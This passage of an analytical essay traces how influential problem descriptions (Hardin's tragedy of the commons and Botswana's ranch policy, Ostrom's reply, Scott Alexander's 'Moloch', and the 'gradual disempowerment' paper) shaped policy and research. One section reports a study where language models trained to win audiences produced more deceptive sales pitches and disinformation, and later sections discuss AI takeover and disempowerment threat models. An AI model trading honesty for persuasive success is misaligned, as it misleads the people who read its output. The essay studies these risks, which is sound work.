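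Communal grazing wasn't working well either. Lawry and colleagues, who favour keeping some form of communal tenure, describe almost no grazing controls, widespread land damage and growing inequality under the existing system. They also think some writers exaggerate how strictly chiefs had once controlled grazing. Khama was right that the commons were in trouble, so the policy's failure is stronger evidence against the remedy than against the claim that Botswana needed one.

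### Did the essay cause the policy?

Runge (1985), in *The Tragedy of the Commons and Resource Management in Botswana*, sees Hardin's direct influence in both the White Paper that set out the policy and the earlier consultants' report on which the government based it. In that report, Chambers and Feldman found an "inherent contradiction" between private herds and communal land, and recommended assigning each piece of pasture to a person, a defined group or an organisation.

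A resemblance between texts is weak evidence that one caused the other, especially when the idea is old. According to Hitchcock and Nkwe, the claim that people won't improve land without exclusive access dates back to the early colonial period. The colonial government later set up ranching blocks on communal land to demonstrate "modern" methods, long before Hardin wrote about pastures. Donors also promoted ranching schemes in Kenya, Nigeria and Senegal, so Botswana might well have tried something similar even if Hardin's essay had never appeared.

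The government had other reasons for wanting ranches. Holland (1994) points out in *Tribal Grazing in Botswana and the Tragedy of the Commons* that beef was the country's main source of foreign exchange. Banks would not lend to cattle owners who lacked collateral, but a rancher could mortgage a lease. The population was growing, private boreholes had weakened local control of grazing, and many people thought that chiefs allocated land arbitrarily.

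Large cattle owners also stood to profit. By the time of Taylor's assessment, people were selling ranch leases for $100,000 to $400,000, while the annual rent on an average ranch was about $560. Anyone who could get such a lease had good reason to support the policy, whether or not it protected the grass.

Officials' actions are more revealing than Khama's choice of words. Hardin's argument is about the lack of limits, so officials acting on it should have fought hardest for stock limits. Instead, they gave up the limits and kept the leases. They also went ahead with commercial ranches even though the public consultation found that most groups that discussed the policy did not want them in their areas. This weakens the explanation that officials believed the argument but found limits too unpopular to impose.

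The essay therefore probably justified the policy more than it drove it. Even so, a scientist's simple argument can help a government defend a policy and make the policy harder to abandon. Botswana extended the approach in 1991, and land boards had marked out another 602 ranches by the end of 2005. Taylor found that policymakers still relied mainly on the tragedy of the commons to justify enclosure, although ministry specialists knew the research against it. One official who oversaw the work described doing it "with long arms", a Setswana expression for acting out of duty rather than conviction.

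A historian could test this judgment by comparing ranching proposals from before December 1968 with later ones. If the later proposals made stronger claims for private leases, or met less resistance from donors and officials, the essay would deserve more of the blame.

### Open access and common property

Hardin also mistakenly drew conclusions about common property from a description of open access. Under open access, anybody may use a pasture and nobody limits how much they take. Under common property, a particular group owns the pasture and can keep outsiders away and make rules for its members.

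Two economists, Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup and Richard Bishop, made this objection in 1975, the year of Khama's speech. *The Drama of the Commons* (Dietz, Dolšak and colleagues, 2002) quotes their summary: "common property is not everyone's property." Hardin eventually conceded much of the point, writing in *Science* in 1998 that the most serious mistake in his essay had been leaving out the word "unmanaged."

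If a pasture has no rules, somebody needs to supply some. But if its users already have rules that work, a government that takes the pasture away from them may destroy the only protection it has.

Botswana's commons were once managed to some extent. Holland explains that each village consisted of wards, and that the head of each ward oversaw grazing in its area. Herders needed the ward head's permission to graze there. The ward head couldn't deny anyone grazing land altogether, but could say that the range was full and send them elsewhere. This worked while other land was available, but weakened as land filled up and private owners drilled boreholes, since whoever controlled the water effectively controlled the grass around it.

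Official reforms weakened local control further. In 1970 land boards took over the chiefs' power to allocate land, and in 1993 parliament opened each tribe's land to any citizen of Botswana. Villagers later complained that wealthy outsiders were bringing in large herds, and felt powerless to stop them. Taylor concludes that many communal areas had come to resemble open-access land, and that the tragedy of the commons had become "a self-fulfilling prophecy".

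Nothing suggests that herders overgrazed because they had heard of Hardin, so the prophecy did not work like Merton's bank run. Taylor claims that the government treated communal land as if nobody managed it, and then weakened the people who might have managed it. This probably explains only part of the change. Boreholes and the growth of a cash economy had been undermining local control for decades, and Lawry and colleagues doubt that traditional authorities could have coped with these changes on their own.

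Other governments chose state ownership, the second of Hardin's two remedies, and sometimes got similar results. Dietz and colleagues report that many countries, particularly poorer ones, nationalised forests, pastures and coastal fisheries in the 1960s and 1970s. This made local rules illegal, but governments often had too few staff to enforce the new ones, so people raced to take what they could. Hardin was not the only source of this advice, since resource economists had also argued for a single owner, private or public.

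### Ostrom's reply

The best-known answer to Hardin came from Elinor Ostrom, an American political scientist who won the Nobel Prize in economics in 2009. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she compared places where people had shared a resource for generations with places where sharing had failed. One success was Törbel, a Swiss village that the anthropologist Robert Netting had studied. Under a rule from 1517, villagers could send only as many cows to the shared summer pasture as they could feed through the winter. This tied the size of each herd to the owner's supply of hay, which neighbours could judge for themselves. A local official fined anyone who sent too many cows and kept half of each fine, which gave him a reason to look for violations.

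Ostrom concluded that lasting arrangements tend to meet eight conditions. People know who may use the resource and where its boundaries lie. The rules suit local conditions, and the people who have to follow them can help change them. Monitors answer to the users, penalties start small and increase for repeat offenders, and there is a cheap way to settle disputes. The government accepts the group's right to organise itself, and larger systems consist of smaller ones that manage their own affairs.

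These findings are consistent with the pasture arithmetic, but they show that herders can sometimes change the gains and losses in it themselves, without waiting for a private owner or a ministry. The fine in Törbel worked like a grazing charge, and the monitor gave herders more reason to believe that others would obey too.

Other critics questioned whether Hardin had chosen the right game. By Dietz and colleagues' account, Runge argued that villagers who expect to live beside the same families for generations would usually rather hold back if they can count on their neighbours to do the same. Holland thought that people would still gain by cheating, but pointed out that an agreement can help its members even if some people refuse to join. In the earlier pasture example, if seven herders agree to hold back and the other three each add an animal, the seven lose 4.5 each, compared with 5 each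 when all ten add one. If only six agree to hold back, they lose 6 each, so they would be better off without the agreement.

Dietz and colleagues list three circumstances in which shared ownership is likely to do better than private ownership: private rights are expensive to enforce, the land produces little of value, and nobody can predict where the good grazing will be. Much of Botswana fits all three. Suppose rain falls on half of a range each year, but nobody knows in advance which half. Herders who share the whole range can follow the rain. If fences divide it into ten ranches, about five owners will have more grass than they can use while the other five have almost none.

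Ostrom never claimed that sharing always works, and arrangements that have survived for centuries are better evidence of what success involves than of how often it happens. Later researchers broadened the evidence by recording the same features of about 50 irrigation systems and 50 coastal fisheries, and then of more than 100 irrigation systems in Nepal. In experiments, Hardin's prediction held when people played a commons game once and couldn't communicate. Dietz and colleagues therefore treat his model as a special case rather than a general law.

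Community management of African rangeland was still largely unproven when Taylor wrote. Taylor found remarkably few formal schemes, and most had limited success. In one West African project, herders divided common land into grazing camps while outside staff were present and apparently gave up the system after the staff left. Taylor thinks political pressure for ranches prevailed in Botswana partly because land-use planners had no working alternative to offer. Ostrom's research had shown that there were remedies besides Hardin's two, but it did not give officials in Botswana a scheme to adopt.

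### Credit for a productive mistake

Hardin's defenders could count this research as a benefit of the name. A bibliography of English-language work listed 17 titles from before his essay that contained terms such as "commons" or "common property". The number had reached 115 by 1984, and researchers published another 573 such works between 1996 and 2000. Dietz and colleagues attribute much of the early growth to reactions against Hardin, though they also mention alarming news about declining fish stocks.

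Some of this work would have happened anyway. Ostrom finished a doctoral thesis on groundwater management in California in 1965, three years before the essay appeared, and academic publishing was growing. A shared name did not bring the critics together quickly, either. Until the mid-1980s, scholars who studied African forests often knew nothing of colleagues who studied African pastures. A panel that the US National Research Council appointed in 1983 did much to connect them by developing a common framework and holding a conference in 1985.

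Hardin still deserves some credit for making a claim definite enough for others to check. Anthropologists could visit a shared pasture and see whether its users had ruined it. A vaguer warning about human selfishness would have been harder to refute, and people would probably have learned less from it.

The research came too late for many of the people affected by policies like Botswana's. Ostrom's book appeared 15 years after Khama's speech, and Botswana extended its ranching policy the year after the book came out. People who had lost grazing or hunting land mostly did not get it back. Locher also points out that researchers on the commons have helped to keep Hardin's argument alive by so often explaining it before rejecting it.

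The research was a benefit of the debate Hardin started, but it is only a partial defence of his essay. He could have prompted much the same research by stating that his model assumed a pasture without rules, and governments would then have had less excuse to apply it to pastures that had rules.

### How a description suggests its own remedy

Hardin's essay is among the most influential descriptions of a structural risk. Within seven years, a head of state used its reasoning to introduce a national policy. The policy did not achieve its main aims. It also went well beyond the evidence, since Hardin had offered a thought experiment and no findings about what happens when governments lease out communal land.

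Hardin did recommend remedies, so his essay is not a pure example of describing a problem without offering one. But his readers ignored much of what he recommended and inferred a remedy from his description of the pasture. If the problem is that nobody owns the grass, giving it to somebody looks like the obvious answer. If Hardin had described herders who never met, had no rules and could not fine a cheat, more readers might have thought of setting up a village committee. The experiments on metaphor may show the same effect, since whole scenarios influenced people more than single words did.

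Authors who describe a problem without proposing a remedy can't assume that their readers won't supply one. They can at least say which features of the situation they observed and which they assumed, and name the facts that would show their account does not apply. In Botswana, officials needed to know who already lived on the land, who decided which cattle could graze there, and whether ranchers could still use the common. Their surveys established who lived on the land, but only after Khama had announced the policy.

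## Moloch: a name for competition that harms everyone

In *Meditations on Moloch*, the American psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2014) applied reasoning similar to Hardin's argument about a pasture to fourteen subjects, from arms races to college degrees, and called them all Moloch, after an ancient god. The game theory behind the essay was decades old, so the essay's influence is a fair test of what a memorable name can add to an idea that specialists already had.

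### Fourteen traps

Moloch appears in the Bible as a god to whom people sacrificed children. In his poem *Howl*, Allen Ginsberg used the name for the banks, factories and armies of modern America. Many commentators take Ginsberg's Moloch to mean capitalism, but Alexander thought this reading too narrow. He read Moloch as an answer to the question of who keeps things the way they are if everyone hates them.

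His first example is an imaginary country with two rules. Everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and citizens must kill anyone who breaks a rule, criticises it or fails to enforce it. Every citizen hates the system, but nobody can safely be the first to stop.

The fourteen cases that follow are meant to be more realistic. In one, a thousand fish farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month if the water were clean. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so if they all pollute, nobody makes a profit. A filter costs $300 a month. If every owner fits one, each earns $700, but an owner who then disconnects it earns $999 while the others earn $699. The other owners then disconnect theirs too, and they all end up earning nothing.

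Alexander saw the same steps in most of his cases. Competitors all want more of something, such as profit or votes. One gets ahead by sacrificing something else of value, and the rest have to do the same or lose. Once they all have, their relative positions are about the same as before, but they have lost what they sacrificed. In the last four cases, which include scientific publishing and the US Congress, competition is weaker and leads to waste more than ruin.

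He named four things that stop life from getting steadily worse. The first is spare resources, when there are any. The second is physical limits, since even a cruel employer has to let workers sleep. The third is that companies have to please customers and politicians have to please voters. The fourth is coordination, by which he meant making agreements and enforcing them through laws or by shunning cheats. He expected technology to weaken the first three, for instance when robots make it unnecessary to attract workers, and doubted that coordination would keep up.

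His proposed escape was a superintelligent AI that shares human values and is powerful enough to suppress all competition. He thought nothing smaller would last, because a country that restrained itself would still face foreign armies and companies.

A fish farmer or a legislator can do very little with this remedy. It might even encourage the kind of race that Alexander feared, because a person who believes that only one AI can end all competition has a strong reason to make sure their own side builds it. Alexander did not recommend a race, but an idea can contribute to policies its author never recommended, as Hardin's did with Botswana's ranches.

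### Why give a system a face?

Alexander used the demon as a metaphor for the system that produces problems such as arms races. He thought that picturing the system as a person makes it easier to notice that nobody is in charge of it.

Brown (2024) gives a more practical defence in *Who is Moloch?*, with the example of an airport baggage claim. A few passengers crowd the conveyor belt, others press forward because they can no longer see, and everyone waits longer. Brown argues that once people have a name and a face for such a situation, they can examine it and plan a way out. At many airports, passengers stand back so that everyone can see, which Brown credits to experience and a general understanding of how the system works.

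A single name can also help people apply a lesson from one subject to another. Someone who understands the fish farm example may recognise the same pattern when people on social media feel obliged to use beauty filters because everyone else does.

Calling the problem Moloch also shifts blame from people to incentives. In Alexander's example of a garment factory, the owner might like to pay workers more but would lose customers to cheaper rivals. Seeing this may help rivals agree on a rule, but it can also give executives an excuse. Alexander wrote that Moloch sets business practices and "no one else has any choice in the matter". An owner with comfortable profits does have a choice, so the strength of the excuse depends on the evidence that competition is severe.

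Some readers say the essay changed them. In the forum thread *Scott Alexander Meditations on Moloch*, one commenter says they learned that much of what is wrong with the world is nobody's fault, and calls this a fundamental change of view. Another was left "a bit confused" and asked what others had got from the essay. These people chose to discuss the essay, and their comments describe what they think, not anything they later did.

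### How selfish do competitors have to be?

The most detailed criticism is the Nintil blog post *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, which goes through the essay case by case. It argues that most of the traps would loosen if people were 95 percent selfish instead of completely selfish. In the country of electric shocks, someone would tell their family that the rules were absurd, trusting them not to kill a relative. The family would agree and tell their friends, and the system would collapse as the disagreement became common knowledge.

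The fish farm example can be used to check the 95 percent figure. Suppose each owner values a dollar earned by another owner at five cents. A filter costs its owner $300, saves that owner $1 and saves the other 999 owners $999 in total, which the owner values at about $50. The filter is therefore worth about $51 to the owner, far less than it costs, so the owner still pollutes. Owners would fit filters voluntarily only if they valued another owner's dollar at about 30 cents or more.

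However, a little concern for others could make owners much more willing to pay for enforcement. If everyone has agreed to use filters and one neighbour cheats, a completely selfish owner would spend no more than $1 a month to stop the cheating. An owner who values a dollar to someone else at five cents would spend up to about $36 a month, even after allowing for the neighbour's loss. Nintil is probably right that small amounts of goodwill matter, but in this case goodwill helps to enforce a rule and can't replace it.

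The podcast Very Bad Wizards raised a related doubt, asking whether Alexander's view of human nature ignores researchers such as Robert Frank, one of the economists who studied cooperation among students. Alexander's essay contains a partial reply, that a trap doesn't require anyone to be greedy. Even if most factory owners are kind, the kind ones may go bankrupt and leave the industry to the others. This reply is strong where losers disappear quickly, as in an industry with thin profits, but weaker for countries, which rarely disappear.

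### How tight is real competition?

The factory owner has a choice unless competition is close to perfect, meaning that any firm that spends a little more than it must will fail. Nintil replies that real markets are not like this. In early 2000, PayPal and its rival X.com were exhausting themselves competing for the same customers, so they merged. Makers of cathode-ray tubes, the bulky glass screens in old televisions, formed a cartel to shrink their dying industry in an orderly way. These examples show that rivals can coordinate, but this may not benefit everyone, since customers may pay more.

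Other essayists have since argued that the despair comes from habitually assuming that if a competitor could become stronger by giving something up, somebody will do it, and so everyone must. But many institutions have kept their standards for generations without losing out to less scrupulous rivals.

Alexander would agree with much of this, as he counted spare resources and the need to please customers among the things that protect people now. The disagreement is about whether that protection is shrinking. If he is right that it is, we would expect companies to cut spending first in industries where technology has made it easiest for new rivals to enter, and to cut it on things customers can't see, such as worker safety. Regulators would learn more from measuring this than from another example of a trap.

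### One god for many problems

A name that covers fish farms, cancer and Congress may be too broad to explain much. *Meditations on Mot* makes this point with a joke that relies on readers being used to blaming Moloch. One friend starts to blame most human suffering on a Canaanite god whose name begins with M, and the other assumes he means Moloch. If another god would fit the same evidence equally well, naming Moloch has explained little.

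Alexander's account does rule some things out if applied strictly. In a real trap, all the competitors would accept a binding rule if it applied to everyone. The fish farmers would accept one because $700 is better than nothing, but companies that receive government subsidies would not, because they want the money. Nintil therefore denies that corporate subsidies are an example of Moloch. They are an ordinary conflict between a small group that gains a lot and a large public that hardly notices its losses.

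This affects the choice of remedy, as some of the essay's cases show:

| Case | What keeps it going | A remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Fish farms | Owners bear a thousandth of the damage they do | A charge of more than $299 a month on farms without a filter |
| Dollar auction | Bidders don't see where the rules lead | An explanation before the first bid |
| Dangerous sweatshops | Owners know about risks that workers don't | A duty to tell workers about the risks |
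| Subsidies to companies | Those who receive them want them | A political campaign against them |
| Arms race | Each country fears falling behind | Limits that each side can check |

The dollar auction is the one case in which description alone may be enough. An auctioneer sells a dollar to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder must also pay their bid. If someone bids a dollar, the person who bid 90 cents will lose that money unless they bid again, so it makes sense for them to offer $1.10, and the bidding can climb to several dollars. Nintil points out that one person could prevent this by explaining the game before it starts. That works because people who understand the auction can stay out of it, an option that fish farmers don't have because they still have to live on the lake.

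A writer who calls both cases "Moloch" may lead readers to expect that an explanation of the other case also applies to the lake. Economists have long had separate terms for most of these problems, along with remedies such as pollution charges and clearer ownership. Readers who know only the name "Moloch" may think they understand the subject without having heard of these terms or remedies.

Some critics also fear that describing competition as a god encourages resignation. Nintil thinks the essay leaves many readers like existentialists, who expect to die in an absurd world with no escape. But Alexander ended it with a call to fight, and Brown treats naming the trap as the start of a way out. Neither side has experimental evidence, but the personification has a clear disadvantage because it gives people no real person or institution to complain to.

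### From a blog to podcasts and a course site

The name spread mostly through people who liked the essay and had an audience. The best known is Liv Boeree, a former professional poker player who calls Moloch the "God of Negative-Sum Games". She has made videos about beauty filters and about competition among news organisations. She also discussed Moloch in *Win-Win vs. Moloch, the many-headed monster that may consume us all* (2023), a Clearer Thinking podcast episode about healthy and unhealthy competition.

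There is less evidence of the name's influence in universities. A website for a Harvard course lists Alexander's essay and describes it as part sociology and part "neoreligious manifesto", but the listing doesn't show whether anyone taught the essay or what students learned. A researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research centre at Oxford, wrote in the post *Moloch* that the institute might study the idea, perhaps under a more respectable name. This suggests that the name was embarrassing in academic work for the same reason it was popular online.

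### Training language models to win an audience

In the most substantial research to use the name, *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied whether language models become less honest when developers train them to win over an audience. They trained two small models with downloadable weights, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to sell electronics, campaign for election and post about the news. For each task, they used 1,024 real product descriptions, candidate biographies or news articles for training and another 1,024 for testing.

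During training, a model wrote two messages about the same item. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then played 20 people with different backgrounds, who commented on each message and chose one. In the first training method, the model learned to imitate the message most of them chose. In the second, it also learned to predict their comments. El and Zou then had GPT-4o check new messages for five kinds of harmful content, including false claims about products. The models had been instructed to stay truthful.

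Both methods usually made the messages more popular. After training with the first method, Llama's sales pitches beat the untrained version's in 56.3 percent of comparisons, where 50 percent would be a tie. Human judges also chose pitches from Llama trained with the second method over the untrained version's 520 times out of 925.

Harmful content usually increased too. The table shows how often it appeared before and after training with the second method. El and Zou also repeated the training with an audience defined only by traits such as age and income, and the last column gives the average relative change in that repeat across both models and both methods.

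| Harmful content | Qwen | Llama | Change with the other audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about products | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% | +18.0% |
| Populist rhetoric | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% | +19.3% |
| Election disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% | 0.0% |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% | −5.7% |
| Disinformation in news posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% | +9.2% |

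The most striking figure in the paper's summary is a 188.6 percent rise in disinformation on social media. This is Qwen's increase from 1.7 to 4.8 percent of posts, or about 32 more posts out of 1,024. Llama's disinformation on the same task fell by 28.9 percent. The summary also pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales gain comes from the first training method and the rise in deception from the second. That rise amounts to about three more deceptive pitches out of 1,024.

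The study is decent evidence that training a model to please an audience can make it less honest, especially in sales and politics. It is weaker evidence about competition, because the two messages came from the same model and so no rival adapted to the other. The study also lacked a comparison model given the same amount of training on randomly chosen messages, which would have shown how much of the change came from picking winners.

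Alexander's account also implies that once everyone has made the sacrifice, nobody is ahead. El and Zou did not set out to test this, but their data fit it. Trained models beat untrained ones by an average of three to five points, depending on the task. When models trained by the two methods faced each other, the average gap was only 0.2 to 1.6 points. But both kinds of model usually produced more harmful content than before training.

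The name added little to the research. El and Zou define the bargain as competitive success at the cost of alignment, and cite Alexander's essay in a footnote. Another footnote gives the economists' term, "market failure", with references from 1920 and 1960. El and Zou could have run the same experiment and made the same main recommendation using that term. The recommendation, that those who deploy the models should bear the social costs, is an old idea in economics.

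The title may have attracted readers, but it also confused some. *"Moloch's bargain"?*, a post on the language blog Language Log, goes through dictionary definitions and biblical passages, but the connection with AI remained unclear until the paper's bibliography led to Alexander.

### Looking for a decision

No law, treaty or company policy appears to come from the Moloch metaphor. The nearest candidate is an open letter of March 2023, which the physicist Max Tegmark helped to organise. It asked AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. Arkimedz's *Understanding Moloch* (2023) records that the name came up several times when Tegmark went on Lex Fridman's podcast to discuss the call to slow down. But the letter described an "out-of-control race" without mentioning Moloch, and the laboratories did not pause.

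El and Zou came across a company rule that restrains this kind of competition. When they tried to train one of OpenAI's models on election material, the company's system rejected the job, though it didn't similarly block training for sales or social media. A company has many reasons to avoid an election scandal, and nothing connects the rule to Alexander's essay.

The essay could have influenced officials who never use the word "Moloch", since someone who learned about these traps from Alexander would probably write "collective action problem" in a memo. To look for such influence, researchers could ask people who drafted AI rules which accounts of competition they had read beforehand, then check whether earlier drafts lacked the provisions they credit to those accounts.

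Even so, Hardin's argument reached a speech by Botswana's president in seven years, while twelve years after Alexander's essay there is no comparable case. Botswana's government had land to lease and a ready scheme for leasing it. Boeree and Tegmark brought Moloch to a large audience, but Alexander's essay did not specify which institution should act or what rule it should adopt.

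## Gradual disempowerment: the career of a name since January 2025

The name "gradual disempowerment" had a more conventional start than "Moloch". Six researchers introduced it in an academic paper in January 2025, applied it to one risk instead of fourteen traps, and listed some measures to try. Less than two years later, it is too early to look for an effect on the risk itself, but enough time has passed to see who has adopted the name and whether it has changed what any of them do.

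### How people could lose influence to obedient machines

Kulveit and colleagues argued that people could lose their influence even if every AI system did what its operators wanted, whereas most warnings about losing control of AI involve a system that deceives its developers and then seizes power. They argued that governments and companies serve people partly because voters and customers have some direct control over them. Governments and companies also need people to work and pay taxes, which gives them a reason to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and content. That reason would weaken if AI could do the same work better and more cheaply.

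Suppose a state collects 100 a year in taxes, 80 from workers and 20 from companies. If the workers went on strike and paid nothing, the state would lose at least 80 percent of its income. Decades later it collects 200, 190 from AI companies and 10 from workers. The state could now afford to treat its citizens better than ever, but a strike would cost it only 5 percent of its income, so ministers would have less to fear from ignoring one.

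Citizens could still vote for a share of the new wealth, but Kulveit has compared this answer to a shell game, because people meet each doubt by pointing to a different protection. When he asks about wages, people tell him the state will redistribute income. When he asks why the state would still listen to citizens, they point to culture and democratic institutions. Each answer is reasonable by itself, but AI could weaken all of these protections at once. Companies that grow rich from AI could spend the money on lobbying and persuasion, and governments could use AI to shape what their citizens believe.

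This is a structural risk because it can happen without anyone wanting it. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, describes a company whose share price collapses after its board overrules its AI systems, because the systems had the better strategy. A politician who refuses to use AI advisers may lose to one who accepts them.

The least certain step in the argument is that institutions that need people less will serve them worse. Governments that rely on oil revenue depend less on their citizens' taxes, and many of them are authoritarian. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions can outlast the dependence that helped create them. AI might put more strain on them than oil does, because it could also replace officials, soldiers and journalists. That would require AI to keep improving, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises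 several accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming uninterrupted progress. 80,000 Hours says that if people avoid the other dangers of AI, advanced systems may help them deal with this one.

Kulveit and colleagues wanted their description to prompt technical research and work on governance. They suggested ways to measure human and AI influence, rules requiring human oversight, progressive taxes on revenue from AI, and AI "delegates" that would represent people's interests. Their paper therefore does more than name the risk, but some of these measures face the same problem it describes. If one country alone taxes AI heavily, for example, it may lose AI companies to its neighbours.

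### A new name for an older worry

One of the authors has written that the paper coined the term, but Eisenpress (2024) had already used a very similar one in *Gradual AI Disempowerment*, an article published by the Future of Life Institute in February 2024. Eisenpress argued that companies would have to appoint AI managers or lose to rivals that did, and that political parties would come to depend on AI in the same way. Eisenpress also expected an AI with an open-ended goal, such as increasing sales, to seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. Kulveit and colleagues' scenario doesn't require this.

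People in the field would probably have discussed the risk without the paper, perhaps under several different names. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had described a slow loss of control in *What failure looks like* in 2019. Another researcher recalled first hearing arguments much like the paper's in October 2024, three months before it came out.

Still, the paper seems to have made the discussion easier. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed it as the good paper that the subject had lacked, after trying to make a similar point himself "with little success". He also knew of no good solution. This is one reader's experience, and it doesn't separate the effect of the name from that of the argument. But unlike most evidence of uptake, it compares how people received the idea before and after the paper.

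### From a paper to CBS News

The paper's six authors produced much of the early publicity themselves. In May 2025 one of them, David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, wrote a Guardian article titled "Better at everything: how AI could make human beings irrelevant". The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Are humans becoming obsolete?* lists the four steps he proposed: tracking AI's influence, oversight and regulation, helping people to organise and speak up for themselves, and learning how to steer civilisation. The last step is more a restatement of the problem than a solution.

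In July 2025, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues presented an eleven-page version at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the main conferences in the field. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) called for research and governance aimed specifically at this risk. It was a position paper, which argues a case rather than reporting an experiment. Its acceptance shows that reviewers thought the argument deserved discussion, but not necessarily that they agreed with it.

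80,000 Hours has published a profile of the problem and interviewed Duvenaud in August 2025. According to a summary credited to Robert Wiblin, Duvenaud gave a 70 to 80 percent chance that humanity will lose much of what it values by 2100. 80,000 Hours is much less certain in its profile, which it classes as "exploratory" in depth. It says it is unclear which interventions are best and mainly recommends more research.

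By October 2026 the name had reached a national broadcaster. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026), published on 19 October, told readers that researchers thought the time to prepare was now. The headline suggests that the name had not spread far among the public, since an editor could assume after nearly 21 months that most readers had never heard of the idea. The reporter, Shaun Raviv, had a fellowship from a non-profit that supports news coverage of AI, so the article is weaker evidence of growing public interest than one by a regular political correspondent would be.

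Other researchers have also taken up the idea. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) draws on the paper to examine in more detail how people have control and how they can lose it. This is more independent uptake than an article by Duvenaud, but it is still uptake among researchers, and Landry and colleagues' survey is a reason not to assume that decisions will follow.

### What expert panels made of it

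*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is the clearest sign of wider attention. Its section on loss of control cites Kulveit and colleagues and describes understanding "gradual disempowerment dynamics" as valuable. It also recommends informed conversations among scientists and policymakers about how to keep meaningful human control over institutions. The description has therefore helped to put gradual disempowerment on a research agenda, though the recommendations are for more description and discussion.

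Duvenaud and his co-author Raymond Douglas both belonged to the writing group of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but the phrase "gradual disempowerment" does not appear in the report's table of contents. The report covers related matters under "labour market impacts" and "risks to human autonomy", and puts loss of control in a separate chapter on malfunctions, which separates things that Kulveit and colleagues wanted readers to see as one process.

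The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the United Nations General Assembly set up, doesn't use the term "gradual disempowerment" in the executive summary of its preliminary report. The panel does warn there that a few companies and countries control most AI, that this could undermine democratic accountability, and that AI may shift wealth from labour to capital. These warnings are parts of the same argument, but the summary omits the claim that connects them, which is that institutions may stop serving people once they no longer need them.

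The name has also appeared in at least one numerical forecast. An anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* cited gradual disempowerment, along with the danger that values become permanently fixed, as a reason for estimating a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if current practice continues. With pragmatic, low-cost safeguards, the expert lowered the estimate only to 5 percent, because such safeguards seldom address these failures. The idea clearly affected this expert's judgment, but this is only one person's forecast.

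Promises by politicians or company leaders to keep humans in control of AI are weak evidence of the paper's influence. The governments that met at Bletchley Park in 2023 had already listed control among the risks of advanced AI. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, so Kulveit and colleagues' later call for such rules can't have caused that requirement. It would be better evidence if a minister worried about AI systems that obey and asked, for example, why a future government would listen to citizens who pay only a twentieth of its taxes.

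No government or company appears to have adopted a rule because of the paper. One reason may be that even people who find the argument important don't know what to do about it. An AI alignment researcher, commenting on Kulveit's account of his conversations, admitted to being unable to refute the concern, but had many ideas about technical alignment and none about gradual disempowerment. The researcher noticed an impulse to dismiss gradual disempowerment in order to keep working on technical alignment. Kingdon's theory would predict this lack of action on a problem with no known solution.

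### Is it a good name?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who used to work at OpenAI, predicts that people will misuse the term "gradual disempowerment". He cites as a precedent Christiano's work, which described AI catastrophes that were slower and less dramatic than those in earlier accounts. Ngo values much of this work but thinks some of it gave intellectual cover to people, especially at AI companies, whose safety research wasn't even meant to work on much more powerful systems. He expects "gradual disempowerment" to be used similarly, because people who are uncomfortable with talk of an AI takeover can adopt the term and still present themselves as working on AI safety. For his own research, Ngo prefers headings such as "understanding power".

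Kulveit replied that "understanding power" can't replace the name "gradual disempowerment", because it is a field of study and gradual disempowerment is a process. Anyone who gave up the name would have to invent another or stop thinking about the process. The authors already organise research under the label "Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria" (AGI is artificial general intelligence), even though the more famous name would be easier to promote. Kulveit also thinks the idea of gradual disempowerment is inconvenient for people at AI companies. In his experience, those who want a responsible company to win the race regard it as a distraction, as do people who expect a sudden takeover.

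Ngo then conceded that most people who use the term now are sincere, and that avoiding it completely would go too far. He would use it for the specific danger, but not as a banner for a group of people and ideas. The remaining disagreement is mostly about the future, and somebody could check it. In 2028, for instance, reviewers could judge which of forty AI safety projects, with their labels removed, would still be useful if AI could do nearly all human work. If the projects labelled as work on gradual disempowerment did clearly worse than the rest, Ngo's prediction would look right.

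Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, is more concerned about confusion. In *Consider Tabooing Gradual Disempowerment*, he points out that writers often use the phrase for any scenario in which people lose power slowly, while readers may think they mean the paper's more specific argument. People with quite different beliefs could then appear to agree. One commenter replied that most readers will take the words literally, and another said that writers can clear up misunderstandings as they arise.

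There is some evidence of the confusion Greenblatt describes. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines gradual loss of control as a build-up of smaller disruptions that weakens society until a critical event sets off a catastrophe. It illustrates this with a scenario of gradual disempowerment, although Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't need such an event. Even one of the original paper's authors has listed ten ways of thinking about the idea, including evolution, a criticism of capitalism and "an incarnation of Moloch", and did not fully accept another of the ten, in which people lose their abilities because they rely on AI too much.

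Readers also draw opposite conclusions from the description, as Hardin's readers did. One decided that spreading AI's power more widely is always good, and so did not object to people stealing models from AI companies. Another hoped for a long pause in AI development. A commenter pointed out that the word "disempowerment" makes keeping humans in power look like the answer. If the problem were described as people using power badly, the natural answer would be to make people safer.

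Others fear that the term will become part of present-day political disputes. Gradual disempowerment could plausibly begin with ordinary harms such as lost jobs, so people who care only about those harms may adopt the name and draw money away from work on the long-term danger. Worse, one political party might take up the cause and lead its opponents to reject it. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments don't settle this, because they tested only whether talk of long-term danger distracts people from present harms. So far there is little sign of a party dispute over the name, perhaps because few voters know it.

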